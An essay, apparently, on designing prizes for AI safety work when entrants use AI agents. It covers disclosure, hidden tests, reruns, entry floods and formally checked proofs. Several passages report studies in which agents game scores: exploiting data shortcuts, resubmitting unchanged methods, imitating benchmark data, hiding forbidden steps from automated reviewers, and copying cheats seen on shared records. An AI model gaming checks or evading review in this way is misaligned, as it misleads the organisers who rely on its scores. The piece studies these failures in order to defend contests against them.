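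Requiring entrants to disclose their AI use is worthwhile even though they can leave things out. The organiser can demand prompts, logs and receipts before paying, and reclaim the money if any of these prove false. Entrants should also report what they spent on failed attempts, because the cost of one success is a poor guide to the cost of the next. Voluntary disclosure doesn't seem to be enough, since OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the 372 problems in the October release. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method before seeing its score, then froze the description. The organiser could require the same of entrants to stop them from inventing a tidy explanation afterwards.

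Requiring winners to spend the money on safety work would hardly constrain developers, so it does little to answer the complaint that prizes enrich them. A company that already spends millions on safety can put $100,000 of prize money into that budget and take $100,000 of its own out. OpenAI reports that contributions to its safety and alignment work, measured in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September, which it attributes to hiring, staff moves and the aftermath of a security incident. With changes that large, nobody could tell whether a prize had added anything. The rule works better for a small nonprofit, whose accounts are simple enough to show where the money went.

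### How AI agents game a score

An entrant with an AI agent can try hundreds of ways to raise a score, including some the organiser didn't anticipate. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove shortcuts from their data, but agents still found two that didn't use the weak teacher. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. On the coding problems, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.

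Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The rate is low, but a contest pays for the highest scores, and successful cheating produces high scores.

Reward hacking can also rise sharply when agents see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. Most of the figures come from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

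| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had examined, nearly always marked as rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, with an honest agent's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Agents cheated even without seeing an example. Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, as most contest rules do, and 30 of 68 cheated. Of the agents who had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

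Models differed a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Rates in a real contest could differ considerably, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. But a public leaderboard with downloadable code closely resembles the shared record through which the cheating spread.

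An organiser should therefore check a high-scoring entry before displaying it as accepted, and take down a disqualified entry's code instead of leaving it up with a red label. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The organiser should also pay a small reward for reporting a broken test, so that honest entrants gain from finding one.

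### Hidden tests and fresh runs

The score that decides the prize should come from a test that entrants have never been able to query. Limiting practice submissions is a weak substitute. Wen and colleagues found that a cap stopped the cheating only when it allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Chen and colleagues kept their final test data where the operating system blocked the agents from reading it, and never told them it existed. A public contest can't keep the test's existence secret, but it can block entrants' access to the data.

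The organiser should also rerun the leading methods from their code. If a scorer's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 100 submissions of the same method will score about 5 points too high on average. A fresh run doesn't have this bias, because nobody selected it for its score. For methods that need as little compute as those Chen and colleagues tested, retraining 20 finalists ten times each would take about 100 hours on one chip. The organiser could repeat this on a larger model.

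AI reviewers can help find cheats, but they shouldn't make the final decision. Vaid's reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, though each problem contained a single known kind of flaw. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested whether research agents could locate score gaming in a piece of work, and found that current agents weren't good enough at it. For a large prize, a person should read the winning code.

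### Floods of entries

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center judged 197 written proposals by hand. AI has since made plausible text very easy to produce. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) argues that making papers easier to write and submit has brought scholarly publishing far more papers, of significantly lower quality. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that submissions to the main preprint server have doubled in some areas within a year, and that it's difficult to judge the value of the additional papers.

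Expert judging doesn't scale to large numbers of AI-assisted entries. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that the First Proof project brought 30 mathematicians to Harvard to grade AI systems on ten problems. Across four systems, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. This is a reasonable way to test AI, but using it to sort contest entries would take a great deal of expert time.

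Suppose an AI-written entry costs $5 to produce and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $50,000. Its expected winnings are $50, so entrants profit by sending as many as possible. If 2,000 arrive and each costs $100 in expert time to judge, the organiser spends $200,000 on judging a $50,000 prize. A $100 deposit, returned to anyone whose entry passes a basic check, would make each of these entries lose money on average.

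The deposit needs waivers for people who can't afford it, and it won't deter someone who sincerely believes a chatbot's bad proof. A limit of one or two entries per person avoids the charge, but the organiser then has to verify identities or people will open more accounts. If entries are code, an automatic test can reject most of the weak ones before anybody reads them. Written proposals have no such filter, so they need the deposit or the limit most.

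### Proofs a computer can check

A large number of entries does little harm if a computer can check them all. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, software checks each step of a proof, so the organiser needn't trust the entrant or understand the argument. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set AI agents on open problems, uses a proof checker to decide which solutions count. But only 1,939 of the 57,410 problems it lists have a statement in Lean.

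The remaining risk is in writing that statement. A checked proof is correct, but it may answer a different question from the one the funder meant to ask. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The original problems can also be unclear. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of some of them (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

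Safety properties would be worse, because most have no agreed definition. Imagine a prize for proving that a monitor catches every harmful output:

for every output x, if harmful(x) then flagged(x)

If the formal definition of "harmful" is so narrow that no output meets it, the statement that a monitor flags every harmful output is true of any monitor, and an AI could prove it in seconds. The statement is also true of a monitor that flags everything. The organiser can rule out both cases by requiring proofs that some outputs count as harmful and that the monitor passes nearly all harmless ones. The second requirement is another form of usefulness floor. A proof checker still cannot determine whether the definition covers the harms people care about.

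Short statements built from standard definitions are the safest. The proof of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. A safety organiser could have two people write the statement separately and prove that their versions are equivalent. It could then publish the statement a month before the main prize opens and pay $1,000 to anyone who finds a trivial proof during that month. Entrants with strong AI would be very good at finding one, and it is better to pay them for it at that stage.
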